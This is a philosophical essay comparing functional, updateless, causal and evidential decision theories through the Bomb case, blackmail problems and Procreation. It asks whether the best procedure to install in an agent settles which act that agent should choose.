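An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor's rule was to put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and to leave Left empty if she predicted Left. The predictor errs in only one case in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

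The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never meet another agent or face another choice that somebody has predicted. So nothing she does can earn her a reputation or deter anyone.

### Before the prediction and after it

An installer chooses the agent's procedure before the predictor runs the simulation. Assume for now that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb in Left. Any sensible procedure has the agent take Left when it is empty, since that costs nothing, so the candidates differ only in what the agent does when it sees a bomb there.

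Suppose the installer chooses a procedure that takes Left even then. The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, and the agent pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases the predictor errs and the agent burns. If the installer chooses a procedure that takes Right on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost always puts one in Left, and the agent pays $100. Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad as death. The average losses are then

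Left-taking procedure: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Right-taking procedure: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or very nearly $100.

The Left-taking procedure is the better one to install unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶, far more money than exists. Even with a much less reliable predictor, an installer who counts death as no worse than losing $10 million would choose the Left-taking procedure, as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

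The agent who sees the bomb has a much simpler sum to do.

| | Installer, before the prediction | Agent, looking at the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death | certain death |
| Right | a loss of almost exactly $100 | a loss of $100 |

CDT and EDT agents both take Right, but an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her decision function returns "Left" when she sees the bomb, the simulation returned "Left" too, so the box is empty and she saves $100.

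Somebody who thinks that no loss of money is as bad as a death will say that the installer should choose Right too. A commenter under MacAskill's post worried instead that people judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and the commenter thought that Bomb exploits this bias to make FDT look bad. The proposed remedy was to replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which also removes the objection that money can't be weighed against a life. A Left-taking procedure then loses 10⁻²¹ dollars on average and a Right-taking one loses $100, while the agent who sees the fine in Left must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100, so the two questions still get opposite answers. The agent has no small probability to misjudge anyway, because she can see what each box will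 cost her.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses the case to show that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because expected utility theory is a way of handling uncertainty and nobody needs it to work out what to do when no uncertainty remains. He considers taking Left much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact, and replies that she is certain of her evidence and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. If the agent were only 99% sure that the bomb was live, taking Left would still mean accepting a 99% chance of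 burning to death to save $100.

Several commenters answered that the principle rules out too much. The hitchhiker whom the driver rescues from the desert is certain, once she reaches the city, that paying him will only cost her money. By Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep it. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offered a case with a coin. A good predictor bets an agent $2 against $1 of hers on a fair toss. If the agent loses, she can back out. If she wins, the predictor pays only after predicting that she would have paid had she lost. Agents who would pay average

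0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50,

while agents who would back out average nothing. Now suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. By Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out, and Vaniver objects that the principle prevents her from cooperating with herself across the different ways the coin could have landed.

These cases show that agents who follow the principle can end up poorer on average, which MacAskill can accept. He holds that the hitchhiker should be the kind of person who pays, but that this doesn't make paying the right act. The cases are harder for someone who thinks that the rescued hitchhiker should pay, or that an agent should take one box when she can see both are full, but also that nobody should take Left in Bomb. She can't defend that last verdict by appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs, so she needs a narrower principle. Gauthier's later view would serve, since he thinks it rational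 to keep a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been without it. On this view the hitchhiker should pay, because her disposition to pay saved her life, and the agent who sees the bomb should take Right, because she has gained nothing from her disposition to take Left. The drawback is that the view also implies that the agent who has lost Vaniver's coin toss should back out.

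### Demski's reply

Abram Demski does not think Left is a bizarre choice. In his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction, and he would score agents on how well they deal with everything it produces. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate. The case as MacAskill tells it requires some chance of error, because a Left-taker could never see the bomb if the predictor never erred. The error rate then gives the probabilities for judging the agent.

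Demski again ranks policies by their expected utility on the agent's prior beliefs, and the policy of taking Left scores much higher. This ranking gives the outcome in which she burns only a trillion-trillionth of the weight. Demski admits that UDT in a sense "changes the problem", because MacAskill describes the problem from the perspective of someone who already knows about the bomb. But he thinks he is entitled to make this change because MacAskill's description mentions the other ways things could have gone.

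He also puts the point in terms of a one-player game. A strategy for such a game specifies a move for every situation the player might reach, and it is optimal if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff from the start. Game theorists often also require it to be optimal from each later point on. Demski describes UDT as the result of dropping this requirement. The strategy that is best from the start includes taking Left on seeing the bomb, which is a terrible move when judged from that point on.

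Demski's standard also shows that the theories disagree about whether it matters how the bomb got into the box. Demski notes that if we specify only that Left is very bad and Right much less bad, the problem is the same as Bomb under CDT and EDT but radically different under FDT. Suppose a falling crate of explosives, rather than a predictor, had left the same bomb in the same box. An FDT agent would pay the $100 to avoid that bomb but would take the predictor's, although both would kill her in the same way.

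But Demski's reply may not answer the agent in the room. She can accept everything he says about how the predictor worked, how rarely it erred and how seldom Left-takers see a bomb, yet she is looking at one. Before the prediction, an installer would score a policy over everything the construction produces, but the agent still needs a reason to choose that way now.

Demski compares the agent's complaint in Bomb to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Vaniver similarly compares critics of FDT to people who call the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes Vaniver's comparison and adds that someone whose decision theory makes her take Left will practically never face the bomb. These points are fair to the policy, but the gambler can no longer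 decide anything once the dice have fallen, and the passengers didn't know their plane would crash when they boarded. The agent in Bomb resembles a gambler who has seen the dice and may still take back his stake, or a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash. That flying is usually safe would not persuade such a passenger to board. Vaniver concedes that the step from considering only what one's choice can bring about to considering every connected possibility needs justification, and that the case for it "hasn't been as compelling as I'd like".

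Demski's demand for a construction is reasonable for someone who designs tests for agents, because a test should specify how the agents get into it. An agent who has to choose needn't meet this demand, because she would still face the choice if she woke up in the room with no idea how the bomb got there. The story can also begin at different points. If it begins after the predictor has died, every agent in it faces a bomb that is already there, and the Right-takers do better. Demski can fairly say that MacAskill's story starts earlier, but the agent still needs a reason to judge her options from the point where MacAskill chose to start it.

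Demski's standard, which judges policies by the prior, can favor taking Left even if the agent sees the bomb and doubts the story. One commenter remarked that anyone who sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than unlucky. Suppose that before entering, the agent gave a one in a billion chance to somebody putting a bomb in Left whatever she is disposed to do. If she is disposed to take Left and then sees a bomb, this possibility is 10¹⁵ times more probable than an error by the reliable predictor, so she should be almost certain that the bomb has nothing to do with her choice. By the prior, however, the policy of taking Left carries only a one in a billion risk of death. If she counts death as equal to losing $10 million, that risk costs her one cent, while the policy of taking Right costs $100.

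### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai wrote in another comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that one version of MacAskill's argument does work, at least if we apply UDT to humans and not to AIs. He begins by pointing out that MacAskill says the predictor ran a simulation of the agent but doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb.

Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, as anyone would, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. A real agent with the same procedure who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. The real agent's response to the bomb had no influence on the simulation, because the simulated agent never saw a bomb, so even a UDT agent takes Right. The best procedure to install then takes Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb.

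| | Simulation sees an empty box | Simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death | a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death |
| Take Left if empty, Right if there is a bomb | a 10⁻²⁴ chance of losing $100 | almost certain loss of $100 |

MacAskill's argument depends on the right-hand column, because in the left-hand column the installer and the agent agree and Bomb is no objection to FDT.

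Dai points out that an agent who sees a bomb there can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, thought she should take Left, because by the probabilities in the story she is almost certainly the simulation. But that follows only if she is disposed to take Left, since then the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does. If she is disposed to take Right, both see a bomb, and she is about as likely to be either.

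Dai considers an agent who is selfish in that she cares only about the person she calls "me". The agent reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen. If she is real, taking Left will burn her, so she should take Right. Dai thinks this is the intuitively correct answer for her and that UDT can't give it. In UDT, utility depends on the whole history of the world, and nothing in that history marks which person is "me". A UDT agent who might be the simulation therefore has to count the $100 that her choice could save her real counterpart, as if she were altruistic towards her copies.

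Humans plausibly have selfish values of this kind, and Dai thinks a decision theory for humans may have to accommodate them. But he thinks it makes no sense to build an AI with them. On this issue at least, he considers UDT a fine way to think about how AIs should ideally decide.

Another commenter objected that, before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai, the originator of UDT, agreed, but he answered that she could say she had made no such commitment and that taking Right was rational given her values. He didn't know how to reply to her unless someone could show that such values are wrong. He thus accepted that the commitment she would have wanted to make beforehand doesn't settle what she should do now.

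Dai distinguishes between two kinds of values, and this distinction only partly matches the one between humans and AIs. A person might care about her copies as much as herself, and an AI might be selfish in Dai's sense. One commenter suggested that an AI that pursues the particular reward signal in front of it would be selfish in much this way. An installer may be able to avoid the problem by leaving selfishness out of an AI's values.

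Dai's argument doesn't avoid the whole problem, because it needs a simulation that could wonder whether it is real. If the predictor made her forecast another way, such as by studying the agent's brain, the agent who sees the bomb knows that she is real, and Armstrong thinks she should then take Right. Another commenter suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would also have to be conscious, but this is much more disputable than anything in MacAskill's story. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* restates the case as "Bomb*", without the simulation. In this version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb, and an agent who takes Right spends a few hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100.

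The two questions still get opposite answers if the AI in that room is unselfish. Suppose it wants only to preserve the last archive of human writing, which it carries with it. Its values concern the whole history of the world, as UDT requires, and it has no copies to worry about. It can see that taking Left will destroy the archive, while taking Right would damage one page. Its builder would still have wanted it to take Left, for the same reason as before.

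### Bomb and the four claims

Bomb is good evidence for the further-question claim, that the installer's question is a good one in its own right. The better procedure to install takes Left, but the better act for the agent who sees the bomb, judged by its effects on her, is to take Right. The installer and the agent want the same things for the agent, and neither has made a mistake, so their questions would have the same answer if the installer's were just the agent's reworded.

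The case is too rare to give the urgency claim much support. If a billion Left-taking agents faced the boxes every second, one of them would meet a bomb about every 32 million years. A builder can reasonably ignore that agent, which gives her a reason to work on other problems and a reason not to reject a procedure for what it does in Bomb. Bomb cases are harder to ignore when the predictor is worse. If it errs once in 100,000 cases and a million Left-takers face the boxes, about ten of them will burn. The builder may still find this acceptable, but the agents who burn have a practical stake in the question of what to do.

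Bomb counts most strongly against the explanation claim, on which acts are rational because the best procedure yields them. This claim implies that it is rational for the agent to take Left and burn. The restriction that helped with Parfit's robber, which counts an act as rational only if the prospect of that act helps make the disposition good, doesn't help here. The prospect of taking Left at the sight of a bomb is what keeps bombs out of the box. A defender also can't point to anyone who benefits, since MacAskill's story has only one agent, who dies to save $100. Schmied notes that proponents sometimes describe her as helping the 10²⁴ − 1 other versions of herself who find Left empty, though we have no reason to think that these versions exist.

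A defender can consistently accept this result, and Demski does. He holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies and that the best policies should take the best actions, which amounts to the transfer step. He thinks that distinguishing these levels carefully clarifies the argument for FDT without blocking it. But a defender can't support the transfer step here by citing the Left-taking policy's high score, because MacAskill grants that one should have the best disposition but denies that this makes its acts right. Anyone who is more confident that the agent should not burn than that rational acts must come from the best procedure has good reason to reject the explanation claim.

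The replacement claim avoids this embarrassment. If there is no question about what the agent should do, nobody has to tell her to burn. The only question is which procedure to install, and the installer chose well in choosing one that takes Left. But people who defend FDT against MacAskill can't use this reply, because they argue that Left is the correct choice for the agent who sees the bomb. Anyone who does use it must give up both that verdict and MacAskill's, and has no answer for an agent who sees a live bomb in one box and nothing in the other and asks which to take.

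## Whether the installer's question favours functional decision theory

Even if the installer's question comes first, it doesn't follow that the installer should choose functional decision theory (FDT). In Bomb, FDT and the installer both favour taking Left. Yudkowsky and Soares think such agreement is general, because FDT agents get more of what they want than followers of other theories do. We can check this claim by comparing how the agents fare in each problem.

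### Mechanical blackmail

The claim holds up well in the earlier case of the blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanical blackmail. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes an agent who would refuse for one who would pay. (Dollars stand for utility here, so the averages already allow for how bad a large loss is.) An agent who pays is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one who refuses loses e × $1,000,000 on average. The two losses are equal when e is 0.1%. The installer wants an agent who refuses if e is lower than that, and one who pays if e is higher. If the blackmailer also mistakes payers for refusers at the same rate, the break-even point falls only slightly, to 0.0999%.

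At the 0.09% error rate in the earlier example, refusing costs $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but at that rate refusing costs only $110 on average, so she has even more reason to refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, which raises the average loss to $1,100 and favours paying.

With that correction, the example shows a merit of FDT. The theory has no rule against paying blackmailers, and its recommendation changes with the predictor's error rate, as an installer's would. An agent programmed never to pay would do as well as FDT at an error rate of 0.09% and $100 worse at 0.11%.

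### Where the average starts

Take 10,000 agents of each type and an error rate of 0.09%.

| | Agents who receive a letter | Average loss among those with a letter | Average loss among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refusers | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Among people holding a letter, payers are on average $999,000 better off than refusers, but among everyone the blackmailer considered, refusers are on average $100 better off.

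Yudkowsky and Soares measure agents by "utility achieved", the utility we would expect an agent to attain on average if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. This definition doesn't specify where the dilemma starts. If it starts when the letter arrives, repeating it means sending her the letter again, and a refuser loses $1,000,000 every time. She averages $900 only if each repetition includes a new prediction.

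Schwarz proposed a different test in January 2019, in a comment under his own post. He would look at which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test. He adds that he can't prove his test is the better one. For an installer, though, it has the wrong weights, because it gives a refuser's letter the same weight as a payer's. Payers receive 10,000 letters for every nine that refusers receive, and the installer's choice of procedure causes that difference. So if her question comes first, the average over all 10,000 agents is the right measure, and FDT does better than CDT here. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* applies the same measure to Bomb and counts the case in FDT's favour, since nearly all the agents who take Left save $100.

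Two-boxers usually reply that a fair comparison holds people's opportunities equal. In his review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Jack Spencer describes an answer from its editor, Arif Ahmed. Ahmed agrees that opportunities should be equal, but he counts something as an opportunity for an agent if her confidence in it varies with what she intends to do. By this definition, everyone who faces the opaque version of Newcomb's problem has the same opportunities, and one-boxers end up richer. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich. Ahmed's definition wouldn't help the refuser anyway, because once she holds the letter, no intention of hers makes it more likely that the blackmailer passed her over. We would still compare her with other people holding letters, and the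 payers among them do better.

Critics of FDT should also be wary of the average that favours them. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a second blackmail case, XOR blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. The letter explains all this. Suppose 10% of houses have termites, and take 1,000 agents of each type.

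| | Agents who receive a letter | Average loss among those with a letter | Average loss among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 900, none with termites | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refusers | 100, all with termites | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Among people with letters, payers again look $999,000 better off, but this time paying does nothing for them. They hold letters because their houses were already sound. A causal decision theorist therefore compares people whose houses are in the same condition, and finds that refusing is better by $1,000. The installer also favours refusing, because the last column shows that payers lose $900 more. EDT agents pay because paying would be good news about the house, so an installer who expects this predictor won't install EDT.

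Spencer discusses Frustrating Boxes, a problem that counts against CDT. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, one of which contains $100. If a reliable predictor expected her to take A, he put the money in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide. A CDT agent who has come to think the money is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50, so she takes a box instead of the envelope. But people who take a box almost always get nothing. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, they average at most $5, while those who take the envelope get $40. Spencer points out that all these people have equal opportunities, by Ahmed's definition as well as by the two-boxers'. CDT's poor results therefore can't be excused in the usual way, by saying that CDT agents had worse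 opportunities.

| | Installer wants | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error | refusal | pays | pays | refuses |
| XOR blackmail | refusal | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Frustrating Boxes | the envelope | takes a box | takes the envelope | takes the envelope |

Of the three theories, only FDT gives the installer what she wants in every row. If she must choose one of them and expects only problems like these, she should choose FDT.

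### Fair problems

Nobody in those three problems cares which theory the agent follows. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any theory can lose when somebody does care, like the mind reader who pays only followers of EDT. They therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They report that they haven't been able to construct a seemingly fair problem in which FDT loses.

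Yudkowsky and Soares describe fairness only informally, and in note 15 they explain why it is hard to define. In one game, a copy of an FDT agent presses a red or a green button, and anyone who then presses the same button pays $100. An FDT agent always presses the same button as her copy and pays, while a CDT agent may press the other and pay nothing. The fine depends only on which button a player presses, so the game seems to pass the informal test, yet intuitively it is unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a different game, against a copy of a CDT agent. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists. In their conclusion, they still wish for a formal criterion of fairness and say they don't yet know what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

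Schwarz questions what "depends on" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT, and EDT's defenders will call that the right standard. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that claiming success in a class of problems is a weak argument if one can neither define the class nor show that it is interesting.

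The charge is only partly right. People with no stake in FDT can agree to exclude problems that reward a theory by name, since those problems don't test how well the theory chooses. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on FDT's assumptions when they count a prediction as depending on the agent's behaviour. Two-boxers reject that dependence, so they have no reason to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's list of fair problems.

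An installer's simpler complaint is that she can't choose which problems her agent will meet. Suppose she expects one case of mechanical blackmail at the 0.09% error rate, where an FDT agent saves her $100 on average, but the agent might also meet someone who fines followers of FDT $1,000,000. The expected fine outweighs the saving once the probability of that meeting exceeds 0.01%. If she instead expects one transparent Newcomb problem, where following FDT is worth $979,010, she can tolerate a probability of almost 98%. Schwarz says that an engineer who expected enough of this hostility would be wise not to build an FDT agent, and MacAskill says the same of a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake.

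### Testing theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) defends judging decision theories by their success. He compares a decision theorist to an engineer when she invents theories and to a scientist when she tests them. A pharmacist varies the medicine and observes the effect on the disease, whereas a decision theorist uses thought experiments, whose results follow from the description of the problem.

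According to Greene, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary. If we vary the agent's act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary her decision theory, starting from the point at which she could adopt one, theories that recommend taking one box make her richer. A causal decision theorist can accept both results, because both comparisons measure causal effects.

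Greene credits the general attitude to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied a game in which two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, so players who followed it would pick at random and win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule for winning is a rational rule, whatever its justification. Similarly, Greene would first find out which theories succeed and then look for their foundations.

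He imposes three conditions on a test of ideal theories. The agent's beliefs must match the real chances, she must have unlimited power to calculate, and the rewards must not essentially refer to the theory she uses. He explains the last condition with a flu treatment. If somebody poisons every patient who receives it, a placebo will do better, but this is not evidence against the treatment. So a condition much like fairness has a motivation independent of FDT.

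Greene thinks we should vary theories when we study rationality because it is odd to regard an agent's rationality as another thing that holds her back, like weakness or bad luck. In his view, if we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. A two-boxer would ask him to equalise people's options too, as Joyce's Rachel does. Greene's experiments don't settle that dispute, but anyone who grants that the installer's question comes first has already agreed to vary theories.

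Greene's method also shows how hard it is to find a theory that always succeeds. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has made, but if nobody warns her about the prediction, she has no plan to stick to and takes both boxes. Christopher Meacham's theory has the agent follow the strategy she would have chosen given the beliefs she had before any evidence. On a causal reading, that strategy depends on the probability she then gave to living before the prediction. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the prediction was still to come and costs $1,000 either way, so with a nearly perfect predictor the theory recommends it only if that probability was above 0.1%. Greene thinks FDT might avoid this difficulty, because its recommendations don't depend on where the agent is in time. But he suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test.

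Greene also discusses a test, due to Ahmed, that favours FDT over the usual form of CDT. Death predicts whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and waits for her there. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and use it to pick the city. Half of those who buy the coin survive, and nearly everyone else dies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent declines, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and thinks she has an even chance of surviving without the coin. Greene sketches a way for a causal decision theorist to justify buying the coin, and Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT goes wrong in such cases. An installer can make sure her agent buys the coin without settling whether CDT goes wrong.

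Greene's support doesn't extend to cases where the prediction took place before the agent was born, because nothing about the theory she adopts can influence such a prediction. In his view, an experiment that counts the prediction's effects tests an "agent generator" rather than the agent. He says that how well an agent generator does is a fascinating question in some contexts, but that studying it isn't studying the agent's rationality. A company that lets a predictor study its designs before it builds anything is an agent generator. It should design a one-boxer, but on Greene's view that result is about the company's methods and doesn't make the agent's choice rational.

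### Procreation

The timing of the installation also matters in Schwarz's Procreation case. Someone deciding whether to have a child knows that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist. She would rather live miserably than never have existed, so FDT recommends that she have the child.

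With numbers, let a childless life be worth 100 to her, a miserable life 40 and never existing 0. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she would not exist if FDT advised against having children. An FDT agent compares

having a child: 40

not having one: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

and has the child. A CDT agent in her place notices that she already exists, compares 100 with 40, and remains childless.

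If an installer chooses this person's procedure, nothing she installs can change the decision the father made years ago. The installer should therefore choose CDT, or anything else that leaves the daughter childless, so her question favours CDT over FDT in this case. Schwarz explains that an FDT agent considers more than the consequences of her own dispositions. When the daughter follows FDT, she weighs an alternative by supposing that FDT gives different advice to everyone who follows it, including her father, but the installer controls only the daughter. Similarly, the programmer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma who could alter only one agent after the copying did best to make that agent defect.

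Bentham's Bulldog also used Procreation against FDT, and Heighn replied that the problem is unfair. FDT does better in a variant called Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever theory his child follows. A CDT father chooses not to have children, so his CDT child probably never exists, while an FDT child exists but is miserable.

But it is hard to say what is unfair about the original. Anyone in the daughter's position is miserable if and only if she has a child, whatever theory she follows. The problem seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal test, and it meets Greene's condition too. It resembles the game with the two buttons, because the father follows FDT whoever his daughter is, and only an FDT daughter treats his choice as tied to hers. To exclude the problem, a defender of FDT needs the criterion that Yudkowsky and Soares say they lack. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra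 Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a later instalment of the exchange, replies to Heighn that in a world rigged against rational people, being rational sometimes won't benefit them. That may protect CDT as a theory of rational acts, but an installer wants the agent who does well in the rigged world.

Procreation and Procreation* are both legitimate problems for the installer, but they differ in how much she controls. If she chooses one procedure for both father and daughter and wants the daughter to exist, she should install one that recommends having children. If she chooses only the daughter's procedure, she should install one that recommends against it. An FDT daughter can't make the choice the installer would want in both problems, because her father followed FDT in each, which makes them identical from her side.

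A commenter on Schwarz's post, whom Schwarz addresses as artifax, argued that the case is incoherent if father and daughter are certain to choose alike. The father had children only because his own father followed the same reasoning, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor had no such reason, so he would have had no children, and none of the others would exist. So no designer has to choose a theory for an agent in this position. Schwarz replied that he never meant the connection to be certain, and that if it is uncertain, he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

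The regress does suggest a better defence. If the father had no FDT father of his own, his situation differed from his daughter's, and he may have had a child for other reasons. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent considers different outputs that her decision function could give for her own beliefs and observations. Nobody has yet given the account of subjunctive dependence needed to settle whether its output for her father's beliefs would change too. A defender can therefore deny that FDT recommends having the child. But an installer needs to know what the agent would do, and she can't yet work that out from FDT for this problem.

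### An agent who wants other things

Schwarz would answer the installer's question by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she considers their total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her, and she can work this out without considering what her decision function returns.

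For blackmail he suggests a vengeful streak. In mechanical blackmail, publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 as well. Suppose the agent values each dollar the blackmailer loses at w dollars of her own, and resents each dollar the blackmailer gains to the same degree. She then refuses if

−$1,000,000 + w × $1,000,000 > −$1,000 − w × $1,000,

which requires w to be above about 0.998. In other words, she must care about hurting the blackmailer almost as much as about protecting herself. A blackmailer who can predict this leaves her alone as often as she leaves an FDT agent alone, so the average loss at a 0.09% error rate is the same $900. And if a letter does arrive, refusing is the act that CDT recommends given what this agent wants. Her installer and her own theory no longer disagree about what she should do.

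Schwarz offers this to explain how evolution could have produced people who resist blackmail and cooperate, without making them irrational. As a design it has drawbacks. The vengeful agent also refuses to pay at an error rate of 0.11%, where an FDT agent would pay and save $100 on average. She refuses even when the blackmailer can't predict anyone and sends letters to everybody, which costs her $999,000 and deters nobody. An installer who cares only about money has to count these losses in full, however satisfied the agent is with her revenge.

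Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in either version of Newcomb's problem, but replies that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. An installer could extend his method by making the agent dislike taking the second box more than she values the $1,000 in it. But that would mean adding a new desire for each new problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a way to avoid such ad hoc adjustments. They also expect AI systems to face problems of this kind frequently, and Schwarz's agent loses about $979,000 at each Newcomb problem she meets. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world if they followed FDT.

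### Rules of thumb

MacAskill doubts that the best thing to install is a decision theory. He says he is glad not to run CDT, EDT or FDT, because his brain couldn't handle their calculations at every moment. He relies on rough rules, and even when he works out an expected value, he doesn't consider every possible act and state of the world, because that would take years. If we seriously ask what to code into an AI, he expects the answer to be "far messier" than any of the three theories and to depend on the agent's environment and computing power.

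He supports the point about environments by returning to the daughter whom Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see follow FDT. If she might have a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. That hope isn't a reason to install EDT in her. Learning that she avoids cigarettes would be good news about her genes, but installing EDT wouldn't change them and would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking. Another of his examples does apply to installing. If long-dead predictors have filled some opaque boxes, and he knows what is in them but she doesn't, he would want her to follow CDT and take everything. An installer who arrives after the prediction should want the same, but a daughter who follows FDT would still take only one box.

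On computing power, Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with him. They say that maximising over all possible actions isn't realistic, and that they study ideal agents because they expect limited versions to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. That may be true of agents who approximate CDT and FDT equally closely, but it doesn't show that an approximation to FDT beats a rule that approximates neither. Suppose an agent can either follow FDT or obey the rule "never pay a blackmailer", and the two differ in one decision in 1,000, where FDT saves $100. FDT's flexibility is then worth an average of 10 cents per decision. If reasoning about what her function returns costs over 10 cents more per decision than obeying the rule, the installer should choose the rule. For agents with limited time and ability, Greene would similarly specify the problems, the agent's powers and the time allowed,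 and then see which theory has the best weighted average.

If Schwarz is right, FDT's success with blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that designers should install it rather than CDT, because a CDT agent with suitable desires can do about as well. FDT's advantage is then largely confined to problems like Newcomb's, and how much that advantage matters depends on how often agents face them.

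If MacAskill is right, a sensible installer won't put FDT into an agent. Its defenders could still offer it as the ideal that good rules of thumb approximate, much as Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of ideal decisions before anyone builds practical shortcuts. But an installer can compare rules directly by their average results. Where those results conflict with FDT, as they do for an installer who arrives after the prediction, she has no reason to prefer FDT. If FDT is to be more than a rough guide to good installations, its defenders must argue for it as an account of which acts are rational, and so as an answer to the deliberating agent's question.

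## The installer is also a deliberating agent

An engineer who installs a decision procedure in an agent must herself choose among several programs without knowing all the facts. Soares and Fallenstein, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms, remark that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. This suggests that the deliberating agent's question comes before the installer's, because to decide what to install, the installer needs to know which act an agent in her position should choose.

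The argument is most damaging to the replacement claim, which says that no question remains about what an agent should do. The installer is an agent, so the claim implies that no question remains about what she should install either. Restricting the claim to machines, on the grounds that people deliberate while machines only carry out what people gave them, would not solve the problem, because a machine that writes a program is also an installer.

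Wherever CDT, EDT and FDT give different results, the installer has to choose between them even to rank procedures. A defender might also say that the installer's question asks only for a ranking and not for an act, and one can indeed rank procedures without installing any. But the question ranks them by how things go if the agent runs them, and the three theories disagree about what to imagine after that "if".

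The argument is about what justifies the choice of a program. If one program is the right one to ship, that is because someone in the engineer's position should ship it. Engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle decision theory, since people choose sensibly every day without a theory of choice.

### When the theories agree

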